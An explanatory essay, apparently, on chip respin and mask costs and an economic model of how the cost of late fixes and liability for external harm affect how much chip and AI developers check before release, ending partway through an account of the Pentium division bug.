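# Chip respin costs and cheap AI redeployment: does the price of a late fix decide how much developers check?

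## What is a chip respin, and what does it cost?

A computer chip is designed as a set of files. A factory then prints the design's transistors and wires onto a disc of silicon, called a wafer, layer by layer through patterned plates called masks. Engineers cannot edit the silicon, so if they find a design mistake after the factory has begun, they have to correct the files, buy new masks for at least some of the layers and pay the factory to make the chip again. The industry calls this extra round a respin. The new masks alone can cost anywhere from well under a million dollars on an old manufacturing process to tens of millions on the newest, and the product usually arrives months late.

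Some discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) compare respins with fixes to released AI models. The argument is that late fixes to a chip are very expensive, so chip designers check their work thoroughly before manufacture, whereas late fixes to a released AI model are cheap, because its developer can go back to an older version, add a filter or train the model some more. On this view, AI developers lack a forcing function, meaning a cost or constraint that makes developers check before going ahead, whatever their intentions.

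No single published work seems to set out the whole argument, but the claim about chips is standard teaching. In *Week 13*, a set of notes for a Harvard course, Janapa Reddi and Tschand (2024) use the term "irrevocability constraint" to mean that nobody can patch hardware once its design has gone to the factory, whereas software engineers fix their bugs with updates. *Design Conductor* (2026), a paper about an AI agent that designs a processor, notes that one trip to the factory can cost tens of millions of dollars, which rules out fixing bugs in production and helps explain why companies spend so much on checking.

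*Qihe* (2026), a paper on a tool for finding bugs in chip designs, contrasts chips with ordinary software, which a company can patch cheaply over the internet. Extending that contrast to AI models assumes that they are also cheap to fix. The chief technology officer of Foretellix, a veteran of chip verification whose company works on verifying self-driving vehicles, warns that going back to an earlier version of a model and retraining from there may be expensive and slow. The claim that AI developers therefore have less reason to check is an inference about incentives, and only the behaviour of developers could confirm it.

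An AI model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training automatically sets those numbers by adjusting them little by little over a very large body of data. Post-training is shorter training after the main run that shapes how the model behaves, for instance which requests it refuses. Deployment means putting the model into use, typically on servers that the developer controls, and redeployment means replacing or altering a model that people already use. Weights are data, so a developer can overwrite them, but nothing comparable is possible with a finished chip.

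### From specification to production

A chip project begins with a specification, a document that states what the chip has to do. Engineers write the design as code in a hardware description language such as Verilog. Verification means checking, before manufacture, that the design meets the specification. Much of this is done by simulation, where engineers feed the design test inputs and compare the results with the ones they expect. For some parts they also use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a property holds for every possible input. Meanwhile, other engineers turn the code into a layout, which gives the exact shapes on every layer of the chip.

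Simulation cannot test every state a chip can be in. Janapa Reddi and Tschand conservatively estimate that a simple processor with 32 registers and one kilobyte of fast memory has 2^10,000 possible states. A computer testing a billion states a second for the age of the universe would cover about 2^88 of them. So engineers choose what to test, and they miss some faults.

Correcting a mistake takes little more than time before tape-out, the release of the finished design to the factory. *Chat Debugging* (Hu and Ash, 2026), a study of how students find faults in circuits, notes that until then engineers can change everything about a design by editing files, as they would with software. It describes tape-out as final and irreversible, and says engineers check thoroughly beforehand because of these stakes. It also notes that the checking cannot go on indefinitely, because the product has to reach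 the market.

The next step after tape-out is making the masks. *The Dark Side Of The Semiconductor Design Renaissance*, a mid-2022 article by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, likens a mask set to a group of stencils. Every layer needs its own mask, and the most advanced chips have more than 60 layers. A design normally has its own set, but companies that want only prototypes or small quantities can put several designs on one set and split the cost. The factory builds the transistors first, in the base layers. It then adds the contacts that connect to them, followed by several layers of metal wiring, which get coarser towards the top.

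The first chips, called first silicon, come back weeks or months later, and engineers power them on to test whether the design works in practice. Debugging is much harder at this stage because, according to Hu and Ash, engineers can observe few of the signals inside the chip, have limited control over its state and often cannot reproduce a fault.

The factory also tests finished chips for manufacturing defects, which is separate from checking the design. The share of good chips on a wafer is called the yield. A speck of dust can ruin one chip without affecting its neighbours, but a design fault is present in every copy. When a design fault passes all the checks and reaches manufacture or customers, engineers call it a bug escape.

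A project achieves first-silicon success if the chip can go into production from its first tape-out. *Qihe* cites a 2024 industry survey by Siemens, a maker of chip design software, in which only 14% of projects achieved this. The statement in *Design Conductor* that a fix in production "is not an option" is therefore too strong, since companies pay for at least one respin on most projects.

### What a set of masks costs

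Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing process after a length in nanometres (nm), and a smaller number means a newer process with finer features. Mask prices rise steeply with each generation. *Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), a peer-reviewed study of when a custom chip is worth its one-time costs, has the best published series of prices. The researchers drew their figures from design tools in their own laboratory, public disclosures and interviews with industry experts, and interpolated where they had nothing else. A full mask set cost $65,000 at 250 nm and $5.7 million at 16 nm, almost ninety times as much. The SemiAnalysis article extends the range to 3 nm.

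Several other sources give prices for individual generations. Electronic Design's *Share and Share Alike Among Wafers*, an older trade article about companies that share wafers for prototypes, has figures for 130 nm and 90 nm. The University of Cambridge's teaching page *ASIC Costs* has one for 45 nm. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025), which proposes a chip with an AI model wired into it, has a recent figure for 28 nm.

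| Process | Khazraee and colleagues | SemiAnalysis | Other figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 nm | $65,000 | | |
| 180 nm | $105,000 | | |
| 130 nm | $290,000 | | $600,000 (Electronic Design) |
| 90 nm | $560,000 | hundreds of thousands | $1 million (Electronic Design) |
| 65 nm | $700,000 | hundreds of thousands | |
| 45 or 40 nm | $1.25 million (40 nm) | hundreds of thousands (45 nm) | $3 million (45 nm, University of Cambridge) |
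| 28 nm | $2.25 million | over $1 million | $2–3 million (*The Immutable Tensor Architecture*) |
| 16 nm | $5.7 million | | |
| 7 nm | | over $10 million | |
| 3 nm | | towards $40 million | |

The sources disagree most around 45 nm, where the Cambridge figure is several times the one from SemiAnalysis. Age probably explains part of the gap, since a process is most expensive when it is new. The number of layers explains another part: Khazraee and colleagues assumed nine layers of metal wherever the process allowed it, and a design with more wiring needs more masks. Factories also negotiate prices with each customer and rarely publish them. The table is useful mainly for orders of magnitude.

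Recent estimates at the high end of the cost range are fairly consistent. *Design Conductor* puts the cost of a single tape-out at tens of millions of dollars, and Capital Brief's *OpenAI finalising first custom chip design, says Reuters* gives the same figure for a 3 nm chip that OpenAI was planning in early 2025. The article adds that a tape-out typically takes about six months unless the customer pays for faster service, and that OpenAI might need another one if the first chip did not work.

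OpenAI thus designs chips, which it can't alter once they are made, as well as AI models, which it can alter after release. Its chip work has been quick by industry standards. OpenAI says that Jalapeño, a chip for running AI models, took nine months from initial design to tape-out, while Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months from when the company began hiring the team. By either count, an extra six-month trip through the factory would lengthen the schedule considerably.

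### When a few new masks are enough

A respin does not always need a full set of new masks. Many faults are in the wiring, such as a signal that goes to the wrong place or two signals that need extra logic between them. If the designers have left spare transistors on the chip, they can often correct such a fault by rerouting the metal, without changing the layers underneath. They then buy new masks for only a few metal layers. Masks for the upper layers also cost less each, because their patterns are coarser.

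A fix that changes only the metal layers also saves time. Factories commonly hold back some wafers from the first batch after the contact layer, before adding any metal. When the corrected metal masks arrive, the factory can finish those wafers instead of starting from bare silicon.

Practitioners disagree about how much of the cost this avoids. In the discussion under the SemiAnalysis article, one reader argued that a respin should cost a small fraction of the original mask set, because most respins touch only a few masks and a correction leaves about 99% of a mask unchanged. Another reader, who had worked in several chip teams, replied that engineers there used "respin" only for changes that reach the base layers. Those changes need several base masks and most of the lower metal masks, where a modern process has its finest and most expensive patterns. By that reader's account, a respin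 at the leading edge costs nearly as much as a whole new set.

According to the same discussion, even the fastest machine takes around 12 hours to write one mask, and a 5 nm design needs about 65 masks. One machine running nonstop would take more than a month, although a mask maker can spread the job over several machines.

### The rest of the bill

People usually quote the price of the masks for a respin, but the company also has to buy wafers to try out the corrected design. These are fairly cheap. Khazraee and colleagues put a 16 nm wafer at $11,100, and TrendForce's *TSMC’s 2nm Node Reportedly Set for 60K Monthly Output in 2026* (2025) relays a report that a 2 nm wafer could cost up to $30,000, 50% more than a 3 nm one. At $30,000 per wafer, a trial batch of 25 would cost $750,000. Wafers become a serious expense only if the company has already started volume production and has to throw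 finished ones away.

A respin also takes engineering time. Engineers have to find the cause of the fault, design a correction and verify the chip again, because a correction can break something that used to work. Hu and Ash warn that if a team revises the chip before it understands the fault, it may need another revision later. They cite an estimate that a typical chip project spends 35% to 50% of its time on debugging.

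The last cost is lost sales. A chip that arrives four months late misses four months of revenue, and if a competitor's product comes out in the meantime, some customers never come back. Lost sales are the hardest part to estimate, and published figures for the cost of a respin seldom include them. Hu and Ash, for instance, put the cost at upwards of $5 million to $7 million, depending on the process, and the time at up to two months. Their figure covers repeating the tape-out, not lost sales.

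### One respin in money and months

To compare the parts of the cost, suppose a company finds a fault in the first silicon of a 7 nm chip. Each month of delay costs it $5 million in gross profit, meaning sales minus the cost of making the chips. Fifty engineers work on the fix, each at $250,000 a year, the Cambridge page's figure for a hardware engineer. They need two months to find the cause, correct the design and verify it again, and all fifty stay on the project until the corrected chips arrive. The factory then takes two months if the fix needs a full new set of masks, or one month if a smaller fix lets it finish wafers it has held back. A full set of 60 masks costs $10 million, and the smaller fix replaces 10 of them at the average price. A trial batch is 25 wafers at $15,000 each, or half that for part-finished ones. The sales, team and timings are invented, and the prices are based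 on the sources above.

| | Full new mask set | New metal masks only |
|---|---|---|
| Masks | $10.0 million | $1.7 million |
| Trial wafers | $0.4 million | $0.2 million |
| Engineering and re-verification | $4.2 million | $3.1 million |
| Gross profit on lost sales | $20.0 million | $15.0 million |
| Total | $34.6 million | $20.0 million |
| Delay | 4 months | 3 months |

Delay is the largest cost in both kinds of respin. It makes up 58% of the cost of a full respin and 75% of the cost of a metal-only one, while masks make up 29% and under 10%. A metal-only respin cuts the mask cost by 83% but the delay cost by only a quarter, so the total falls by 42%.

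For a chip with smaller sales, the masks can cost more than the lost sales. Lost sales cost more when the monthly gross profit, multiplied by the months of delay, exceeds the price of the masks. For the full 7 nm respin, the break-even point is $2.5 million a month. At 3 nm, with $40 million for masks and eight months of delay (two for the engineers and six for the factory), it is $5 million a month. A company that sells millions of phones or servers is far above these thresholds, but a small firm with a specialised product may be below them. The example also assumes that every delayed sale is lost. If customers wait, the company eventually gets most of the money, and the delay costs less.

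SemiAnalysis likewise argues that the cost of new masks hardly matters to Intel, the largest maker of processors for personal computers and servers, because the company spreads it over enormous volumes, but that delays damage its ability to compete. Each revision takes a few months. Intel first powered on Ice Lake, a server processor, in December 2018 and launched it in April 2021, after six revisions. Its successor, Sapphire Rapids, first ran in June 2020 and was on its twelfth version in mid-2022, still not ready for volume shipment. SemiAnalysis blames weak verification for most of this. Some of its readers disagreed and pointed to changes in Intel's manufacturing process, so bugs that better checking would have caught may not explain the whole delay.

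Mask costs matter more for a start-up. SemiAnalysis had worked with several that released a 7 nm chip for $50 million to $75 million in total, including software. A second mask set at $10 million would add 13% to 20% to that total, and the start-up would have no other product to bring in revenue while it waited.

*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) has a formula for the time side of all this:

E[T_delivery] = E[T_first pass] + Σ Pr(E_k) × E[D_k | E_k]

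Here E[T_delivery] is the expected time until a working chip is ready, and E[T_first pass] is the expected time if nothing goes wrong. Each E_k is a possible respin or other rework, Pr(E_k) is its probability, and D_k is the extra delay it causes. If a project has an 86% chance of needing one respin, as the Siemens survey would suggest, and the respin takes four months, the expected delay is about three and a half months. The probabilities have to come from other sources, but the formula shows how a slower check before tape-out can bring a chip to market sooner.

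The Electronic Design article advises companies to budget for at least one respin from the start, and cites research in which 61% of designs needed one. A respin already in the budget and schedule disrupts a company's plans much less than an unexpected one.

### When the fault turns up later still

All of these figures assume that engineers find the fault in first silicon, before customers have the chip. *Chips with Confidence* (O'Leary, 2016), a set of slides by a principal engineer at Intel, plots the cost of a bug against when someone finds it. The cost is about $1,000 while engineers are still writing the design, and rises through $1 million to $1 billion once the product is out. The slides give no data behind the curve, so it is best read as an experienced engineer's rough estimate of how steeply the cost rises.

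O'Leary does support the top of the scale. Intel took a $475 million charge in January 1995 over a division error in its Pentium processor, and a 2003 analysis estimated that a similar error reaching customers could by then cost $12 billion because the company was selling many more chips. Masks are a negligible part of these sums. The money goes to replacing products that people already own, so the cost grows with the number sold.

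Nvidia's Blackwell, a processor for AI data centres, shows what a late change can cost when a fault is found between first silicon and volume production. Nvidia unveiled Blackwell in March 2024. Quartz reported that in August its finance chief, Colette Kress, said the company had changed the chip's mask to improve the yield, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, added that no functional changes had been necessary. According to Reuters' *Nvidia's design flaw with Blackwell AI chips now fixed, CEO says* (2024), Huang said in October that the chip had worked but a design flaw, which was "100% Nvidia's fault", had kept the yield low.

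Press reports summarised by CRN put the delay at three months or more, with the first chips due in the fourth quarter instead of the third. But Nvidia maintained, according to Fortune, that fourth-quarter shipments were in line with its earlier promise of the second half of the year.

Nvidia did not publish the cost of the change, but its accounts allow a rough comparison between the price of new masks and the loss on low-yield material. Blackwell's manufacturing process falls between the 7 nm and 3 nm generations, so even a complete new mask set should have cost between $10 million and $40 million. Zacks, an investment research firm, reported that Nvidia's gross margin fell by 3.2 percentage points from the previous quarter, partly because the company wrote down Blackwell material with a low yield. Fortune reported that revenue for the quarter was well above the $28.9 billion analysts had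 expected, so a fall of 3.2 points amounts to more than $900 million. A change in the mix of products accounts for some of that, and the published figures do not show how much. But if the write-down was even a tenth of the total, it cost more than twice the highest estimate for a new mask set.

The delay probably cost Nvidia less than the size of the business would suggest. Nvidia's *Earnings Call Transcript* shows that the company expected several billion dollars of Blackwell revenue in the fourth quarter alone, so a one-quarter delay postponed a lot of revenue. But the company also reported strong demand for Hopper, its previous generation, and Quartz quoted it as saying that demand for Blackwell was well above supply. When supply is that short, customers mostly wait. A smaller company with impatient customers might have lost those sales for good.

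Blackwell also complicates the first step of the argument about AI. Verification checks whether a design does what its specification says. By Huang's account, Blackwell's design did, and the fault was in how well the factory could make it. Better verification in that narrow sense might not have prevented the change, so a company that wants to avoid paying for new masks has to look for manufacturing problems as well as logic errors.

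A company or laboratory can sometimes avoid a respin. *Identification and mitigation of memory block timing issue in ITk ABCStar* (2026) describes such an attempt for a chip in a new particle detector at CERN. The factory had already made nearly half of the planned wafers when the team found a timing fault in the chip's memory. To avoid a costly redesign, the team pursued two alternatives in parallel. It preferred to run the chips under different operating conditions inside the detector, but had to test this over the full range of conditions the chips would meet. The other option was to have the factory adjust its process so that the transistors switched faster. This could not fix the existing wafers, so if it had been the only remedy, the team would probably have had to scrap and replace them at great expense.

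Processor companies can similarly use software to work around some faults. After researchers found Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws in billions of processors, software updates reduced the danger on machines already in use. Janapa Reddi and Tschand stress that the underlying weakness remains in the silicon.

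## How does the cost of a late fix decide how much checking pays?

How much checking is worth the money depends on how much a late fix costs and how well the checks work. A short calculation with invented numbers shows how these combine, and it applies equally to an AI product that its developer can patch cheaply.

Let L stand for the cost of a late fix, in millions of dollars. It includes everything the developer itself loses if a serious bug turns up after tape-out or release: the repair, the delay, and whatever part of the harm to other people it has to pay for. Let v be the amount the developer spends on checking beforehand. Suppose that a product nobody has checked has a 90% chance of a serious bug escape, and that checking lowers the chance to

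0.9 × e^(−kv)

where e is about 2.718 and k measures how well the checking works. If k is 0.1, every $6.9 million of checking halves the chance that is left. If k is 0.01, halving it takes $69 million.

The developer's expected total cost is what it spends on checking plus the chance of a bug escape multiplied by the loss:

v + 0.9 × e^(−kv) × L

A developer that wants the lowest total keeps checking for as long as one more dollar of checking takes more than a dollar off the expected loss. It stops when the two are equal, which happens at

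v = ln(0.9kL) / k

where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds only if 0.9kL is greater than 1. Otherwise even the first dollar of checking saves less than a dollar, and the cheapest plan is not to check at all. When the developer does check, the chance of a bug escape that remains is 1/(kL), so doubling either L or k halves it.

### Four cases

If each month of delay in the earlier 3 nm respin costs $12.5 million in gross profit, the eight-month delay costs $100 million. Adding $40 million for masks, and leaving out wafers and engineers, makes L 140. With k at 0.1, the company should spend $25.3 million on checking, which leaves a 7% chance that a bug escapes. Its expected total cost is then about $35 million, compared with $126 million if it skips the checks.

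Suppose an AI developer can fix a serious fault in its product for $2 million in total, and its checks work just as well. Then 0.9kL is only 0.18, so the developer should spend nothing on checks and release the product with a 90% chance of a serious fault. A $5 million round of checks would reduce its expected loss by about $700,000. At this value of k, checking pays only if a late fix costs more than $11.1 million.

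The result changes if the same fault would also cause $1 billion of external harm (damage to people other than the developer and its paying customers) and the developer has to pay a tenth of it. The patch still costs $2 million, but the developer's share of the harm raises L to 102. The developer should now spend $22.2 million on checking, almost as much as the chip company.

In the last case, the chip company has much weaker checks, with k at 0.01. It should spend $23.1 million on checking, which still leaves a 71% chance that a bug escapes.

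| Case | L | k | Best spending on checks | Chance of a bug escape left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | $140 million | 0.1 | $25.3 million | 7% |
| AI product with a cheap patch | $2 million | 0.1 | nothing | 90% |
| The same AI product, developer pays a tenth of $1 billion in external harm | $102 million | 0.1 | $22.2 million | 10% |
| Chip with weak checks | $140 million | 0.01 | $23.1 million | 71% |

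The two AI cases show that having to pay for harm can give a developer a reason to check, as a mask bill does. In this example, checking starts to pay once the developer bears a little under 1% of the external harm. If it bears a tenth, its checking still falls well short of what would be best for everyone together. If it had to pay the whole $1 billion, it would spend $45 million on checking and leave a 1% chance of the harm. The expected harm to outsiders is $900 million when the developer pays none of it, $98 million when it pays a tenth and $10 million when it pays all of it.

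In the two chip cases, a high late-fix cost (L) does little to prevent escaped bugs when checks are weak. The companies spend almost the same amount on checking, yet the one with weak checks is ten times as likely to have a bug escape. Its checks lower its expected total cost only from $126 million to $123 million. To reduce the chance of an escaped bug to 7%, it would have to spend $253 million, which would make sense only if a late fix cost $1.4 billion.

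A large checking budget is therefore poor evidence of a safe product. With L at 140, the best budget peaks at about $46 million when the checks are mediocre (k near 0.02), and a third of projects would still have a bug escape. Real chip projects may be closer to the weak case than the strong one, since few projects in the Siemens survey achieved first-silicon success. But companies also respin chips for reasons other than design bugs, so the survey isn't enough to estimate k.

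### Is the curve realistic?

The exponential curve has a basis in research on software reliability. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, modelled when a software company should release a product. They assumed, as many researchers had since a 1979 paper by Goel and Okumoto, that testers find new bugs at a rate proportional to the number still undiscovered. If testing goes on at a steady pace, the number left shrinks by a fixed percentage every month. If each month of testing also costs the same, the number shrinks by a fixed percentage for every million dollars spent.

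The chance that at least one serious bug gets through falls in step with the number of bugs if the product contains at most one such bug. But if it starts with twenty and checking finds ten, one will still almost certainly get through, so the first few million dollars of checking reduce that chance less than you would expect from the curve.

There is also some evidence against the assumption that returns to checking diminish. *Software Security Economics* examined records of security holes that software projects had fixed and found no support for the idea that the rate of fixes declines over time. The supply of easily fixable holes did not seem to be running out. This evidence is indirect, because it covers fixes to software already in use rather than checks before release, and because programmers keep adding new code with new bugs. Still, if returns stay constant for a long time, a developer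 for whom the first dollar of checking pays should keep checking until it runs out of time or bugs, rather than stop at some intermediate amount.

### Delay on both sides

Checking also takes time. The chip company's L already includes the months that a respin would cost, but so far the checks themselves have delayed nothing. Suppose that each $1 million of checking postpones the launch by a tenth of a month, about three days, and that each month of postponement costs d million dollars in gross profit. A million dollars of checking then really costs 1 + 0.1d million, and the chance of a bug escape left at the best level of spending becomes

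(1 + 0.1d) / (kL)

Higher sales raise the numerator of this fraction for every kind of product. They also raise the denominator for the chip, because L is $40 million for the masks plus eight months of lost gross profit. Higher sales don't raise the denominator for the AI product if the developer can patch it without taking it off the market. The next table compares the chip with the AI product whose developer pays a tenth of the external harm, with k at 0.1 for both.

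| Gross profit lost per month of delay | Chip: spending on checks | Chip: chance left | AI product: spending on checks | AI product: chance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12.5 million | $17.2 million | 16% | $14.1 million | 22% |
| $50 million | $18.9 million | 14% | $4.3 million | 59% |

The chip company delays its launch by less than two months for checking, to reduce the risk of losing eight months later. The delay is worthwhile however much the company sells, and slightly more so when sales are higher. The AI developer gives up sales while it checks, to avoid a bill unrelated to delay, so it checks less when it could be earning more. If it could be earning more than about $82 million a month, it doesn't check at all.

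These numbers probably overstate the effect. A developer with an older model on sale keeps most of its income while it checks the new one, so a month's delay costs it only the extra profit the new model would have brought. A product with more users can also usually do more harm, so L would rise with sales to some extent. And developers can run many checks alongside other work without delaying the release. But when a developer can patch a product quickly, the cost of waiting can matter more than the cost of the checks.

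### Learning before an irreversible step

Delay has a benefit as well as a cost, because the developer may learn something in the meantime. Economists worked out the value of waiting to learn for land before anyone applied it to chips or software. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that when an activity's environmental costs are uncertain, in some important cases the uncertainty itself reduces the activity's net benefit, so an efficient policy restricts the activity.

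Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument in its simplest form. An owner can develop a piece of land now or keep it as it is and decide again later. Nobody can undo the development. The owner doesn't yet know how much the undeveloped land is worth, but will find out before the second decision. The value of keeping the choice open is

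E[max(keep, develop)] − max(E[keep], E[develop])

where "keep" and "develop" are the later benefits of each choice and E means the average over everything that might turn out to be true. The first part is the average result if the owner finds out and then picks the better option. The second is the result if the owner has to pick now, knowing only the averages. The first is never smaller than the second, even for an owner who doesn't mind risk.

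The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest that might contain valuable genetic information. If the owner waits, preserving the forest is then worth 320 if the information is valuable and 60 if it is not, while clearing it for farming is worth 140 either way. The owner can therefore preserve the forest if the information is valuable and clear it if not. At even odds, this averages 230, compared with 190 for deciding at the outset to preserve the forest forever.

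Fisher also showed that this value is formally equivalent to the one Dixit and Pindyck had found for companies deciding whether to invest irreversibly in a factory, so the same reasoning applies to a mask set. Suppose the chip team thinks its design has a 30% chance of containing a serious bug. It can tape out today, with an expected loss of $42 million, or test for another month. The delay costs $12.5 million in gross profit, and fixing the bug before tape-out costs $1 million. If the tests are sure to find the bug, waiting has an expected cost of $12.8 million, which is about $29 million less than the expected loss from taping out today.

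Fisher notes that the option to postpone has value only because the decision-maker expects to learn more by waiting. In the chip example, if the extra month of tests had less than a 30% chance of catching the bug, the team would do better to tape out at once. Weak checks therefore weaken the case for delay, just as they weaken the case for spending.

With a $2 million patch, the same 30% chance of a bug means an expected loss of only $600,000, so waiting a month makes no sense. The developer can also find bugs after release, possibly faster than before it. August and Niculescu describe how software companies collect error reports automatically from users' machines. Firefox's developer, Mozilla, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day in 2010. Microsoft's chief executive told customers in 2002 that such reports had helped the company eliminate more than half of the errors in one version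 of Office. A chip company also hears about faults from its customers, but it can't fix the chips they already have.

However, their results sometimes favour a later release when users report more errors. Bugs in a released product also annoy customers and slow its adoption, and the annoyance does more harm as the number of users grows.

Learning from users works best when the users suffer the fault. A program that crashes can send its developer a report, but if a program helps a user defraud someone else, it may work perfectly from the user's point of view, and the developer may hear nothing. Taking the program offline also doesn't return the money. When a fault harms outsiders, releasing the product can be as irreversible as a tape-out, even if the developer can replace the product in an hour. Learning more before release would then be worthwhile, but the developer has a financial reason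 to do so only if it pays for some of the harm.

Irreversibility isn't always a reason to wait. The OECD chapter uses global warming as an example. Postponing action avoids unrecoverable spending, but the warming that continues in the meantime may be just as permanent. The value of waiting can also be small compared with other factors left out of a calculation. According to the same chapter, a 2002 study of forests in Costa Rica found that it mattered considerably less than properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. For AI products, too, who pays for harm to third parties may matter more than the exact value of another month of testing.

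### Cheap patches and early releases

Software companies have been able to make late fixes cheaply for decades, and economists have modelled how this affects their releases. In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) analysed a company that chooses whether to release a product early with bugs or hold it back for more work, and how much to invest in fixing it after release. They found that the two choices reinforce each other, and that a company that invests more in patching can release earlier.

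The effect arises because a patch is a fixed cost. A company writes it once and can then copy it for almost nothing. A $2 million patch costs $2,000 per customer if the company has 1,000 customers, and 20 cents if it has ten million. Releasing early and patching later, when the market is larger, spreads the cost over more customers. In the physical-goods markets used for comparison, market size does not affect how much quality a company provides.

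Until customers have the chips, a respin resembles a very expensive, slow patch, because new masks cost the same whether the company makes a thousand chips or ten million. Once customers have them, the company may have to replace the chips one by one, as with other physical goods. Intel had to do this with the Pentium. The contrast between software and physical goods therefore helps explain the cost of a recall more than the price of masks.

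In the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a monopolist that can patch its software after release still releases it later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society. Customers would be better off getting a buggier product sooner. The reason again appears to be market size. A monopolist keeps its price high and sells fewer copies than would be socially best, so it has fewer customers over whom to spread the cost of patches and gains less from an early release.

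The same monopolist still releases its product with more bugs than a comparable maker of physical goods would, and spends more on support afterwards. In this model, cheap patching reduces checking before release, but not below the level that is best for the company and its customers together.

When two companies compete in the 2003 version, the one whose product customers value more always releases it earlier than a monopolist would. Its first release has more bugs, but customers can use it sooner and get better support. On this account, releasing buggy software isn't necessarily careless and may serve customers well.

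The conclusion depends on who suffers from the bugs. This trade-off includes only the company and its customers, who get the benefits of an early release along with the bugs. If the bugs hurt other people, who gain nothing from the early release, the socially best release date moves later by an amount that depends on the size of the harm. In the earlier AI example, adding $1 billion of external harm raises the best spending on checks from nothing to $45 million. An amount of checking that is more than is best for customers can therefore easily be far too little once everyone affected is counted.

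Some of the external harm from ordinary software arises because issuing a patch does not remove the fault from every machine. *A Comparative Analysis of Software Liability Policies* points out that many customers don't install patches because testing and installing them takes time and money. Their machines then make the network riskier for everybody else. Companies can also be slow to write patches. Arora, Telang and Hao (2008) modelled their response to reports of security holes and found that they typically release patches later than would be best for society. A fault can therefore stay in place for a long time even when the patch is cheap to make.

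### When the vendor bears more of the cost

Most people use AI models through servers that the developer runs, so the developer can install a fix for everyone at once. The developer also bears more of the trouble from a fault, because it has to keep the service working. In the simple calculation, a higher L always means more checking, so one would expect companies that run their own software to release it later and with fewer bugs than companies that sell copies.

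Choudhary and Zhang (2015), in *Patching the Cloud*, found the opposite. They compared a vendor that runs its software as an online service with one whose customers run it on their own machines. The online vendor pays a larger share of the cost of defects. Yet its most profitable plan is to release earlier, with more defects, and to patch a smaller proportion of them. It also makes a larger profit than the other vendor.

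One plausible explanation is that the vendor can charge a higher price. Customers will pay more for software if they no longer have to deal with most of its defects, so the vendor recovers some of what it spends on defects. Each month on the market is then worth more, which makes an early release more valuable. The calculation with delay can produce the same pattern. The AI product in the last table has a gross profit of $12.5 million a month and L at 102. If L rises to 202 and monthly gross profit rises to $50 million, the best spending on checks falls from $14.1 million to $11.1 million, and the chance of a bug escape rises from 22% to 30%. The developer checks less even though a fault would cost it about twice as much, because a delay would cost it four times as much.

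This explanation doesn't account for every part of the result, such as the smaller proportion of defects patched. But it suggests that the effect of raising L depends on who used to bear the costs that the developer takes over. If customers bore them, they can pay the developer back through the price, whereas outsiders pay nothing back because they don't buy the product. Making AI developers responsible for their customers' losses may therefore increase checking much less than making them pay for an equal amount of external harm.

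As with the monopolist, releasing software earlier and with more bugs is not necessarily worse for society. Choudhary and Zhang found that after patching, the online vendor's software may have fewer defects than is socially efficient, even though it has more than the traditional vendor's. Fixing defects costs money, and some are not worth fixing. This conclusion, too, would change if the defects seriously harmed people outside the market.

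### What makes the respin bill effective?

Two costs of the same size can have very different effects on how much a developer checks. The cost of a respin works well at making developers check because it is certain, prompt, hard to waive and paid by whoever decides how much to check. Any cost meant to do the same for AI should have these properties, or be large enough to make up for the ones it lacks.

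If a chip doesn't work and the engineers can't work around the fault, the company will certainly need new masks. A cost that may never arise has less effect, because a developer that cares about expected cost multiplies it by its probability. A $100 million claim with a one-in-five chance of success adds $20 million to L.

The respin bill also arrives within months of the tape-out, when the same managers are usually still in charge and the product is not yet on sale. Companies discount later costs. If a company expects a return of 15% a year on its money, a $100 million cost due in ten years is equivalent to about $25 million today. Within those ten years, the people who approved the release may also have moved to another employer.

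If a chip has a flaw that needs new masks, the company that decided to tape out buys them and loses the sales. When a release harms people outside the company, they bear most of the loss unless something shifts it back to the developer that chose to release. The same problem can arise inside a company if one team gains from releasing on time and another team's budget pays for the repairs.

Finally, nobody can waive the cost of fixing a chip. A corrected layer needs a new mask, however urgently the company wants the chip, whereas a company can relax its own testing rule the week before a launch. The company avoids the cost only when it can work around the fault or customers will put up with it.

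The effects of weaknesses in these properties multiply. In the third of the four cases, the AI developer had to pay $100 million of the external harm, which led it to spend $22.2 million on checking. If the chance of ever having to pay is one in five and the payment would come ten years later, the $100 million is worth only about $5 million today. Adding the $2 million patch makes L about 7, below the threshold of 11.1, so the developer again spends nothing on checking.

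## Did respin costs make chip verification rigorous?

The usual argument about chips is that the high cost of a late fix makes companies spend heavily on checking, and that this spending produces chips that work. Either claim could be true without the other. Intel is a good test of both because its engineers have published detailed accounts of how they check processors, and because the company once paid a great deal for a bug it missed.

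### The Pentium division bug

Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993, used a faster method of division than its predecessor. The method resembles long division by hand, where you guess the next digit of the answer, multiply, subtract and repeat with the remainder. The Pentium worked in base four and looked up each digit in a table, using the first few binary digits of the remainder and of the divisor. A digit could be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so a negative digit in the next step could correct for one that was slightly too high. But the chip couldn't recover if the table gave 0 when the right digit was 2.

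This could happen because some of the table's 2,048 entries were missing. Intel's designers put 0 in the entries they thought the chip would never use. In 1994 Intel said that an error in a script had left out five entries that should have been 2. *Intel's $475 million error*, an article that reconstructs the table by examining the chip under a microscope, argues that the designers had instead made a mathematical mistake about where the region of 2s ended. By this account 16 entries were missing, but 11 of them had no effect. The chip reached the other five only after an unlikely series of intermediate results, so about one in nine billion random divisions went wrong.

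The Pentium had a built-in circuit for testing this table. It confirmed that each chip held the values Intel intended, but those values were wrong.

Intel's testers found the error in May 1994. The company considered it trivial and quietly corrected the design. In October a mathematics professor, Thomas Nicely, noticed wrong results in his research on prime numbers. Three different Pentium computers gave the wrong answer for 1 divided by 824,633,702,441, while an older machine got it right. Intel's technical support brushed him off, so he emailed magazines and acquaintances, and the trade press reported the bug in early November. Intel then offered replacements, but only to customers who could convince one of its engineers that they needed the accuracy. This angered other customers, and CNN covered the story on 22 November.

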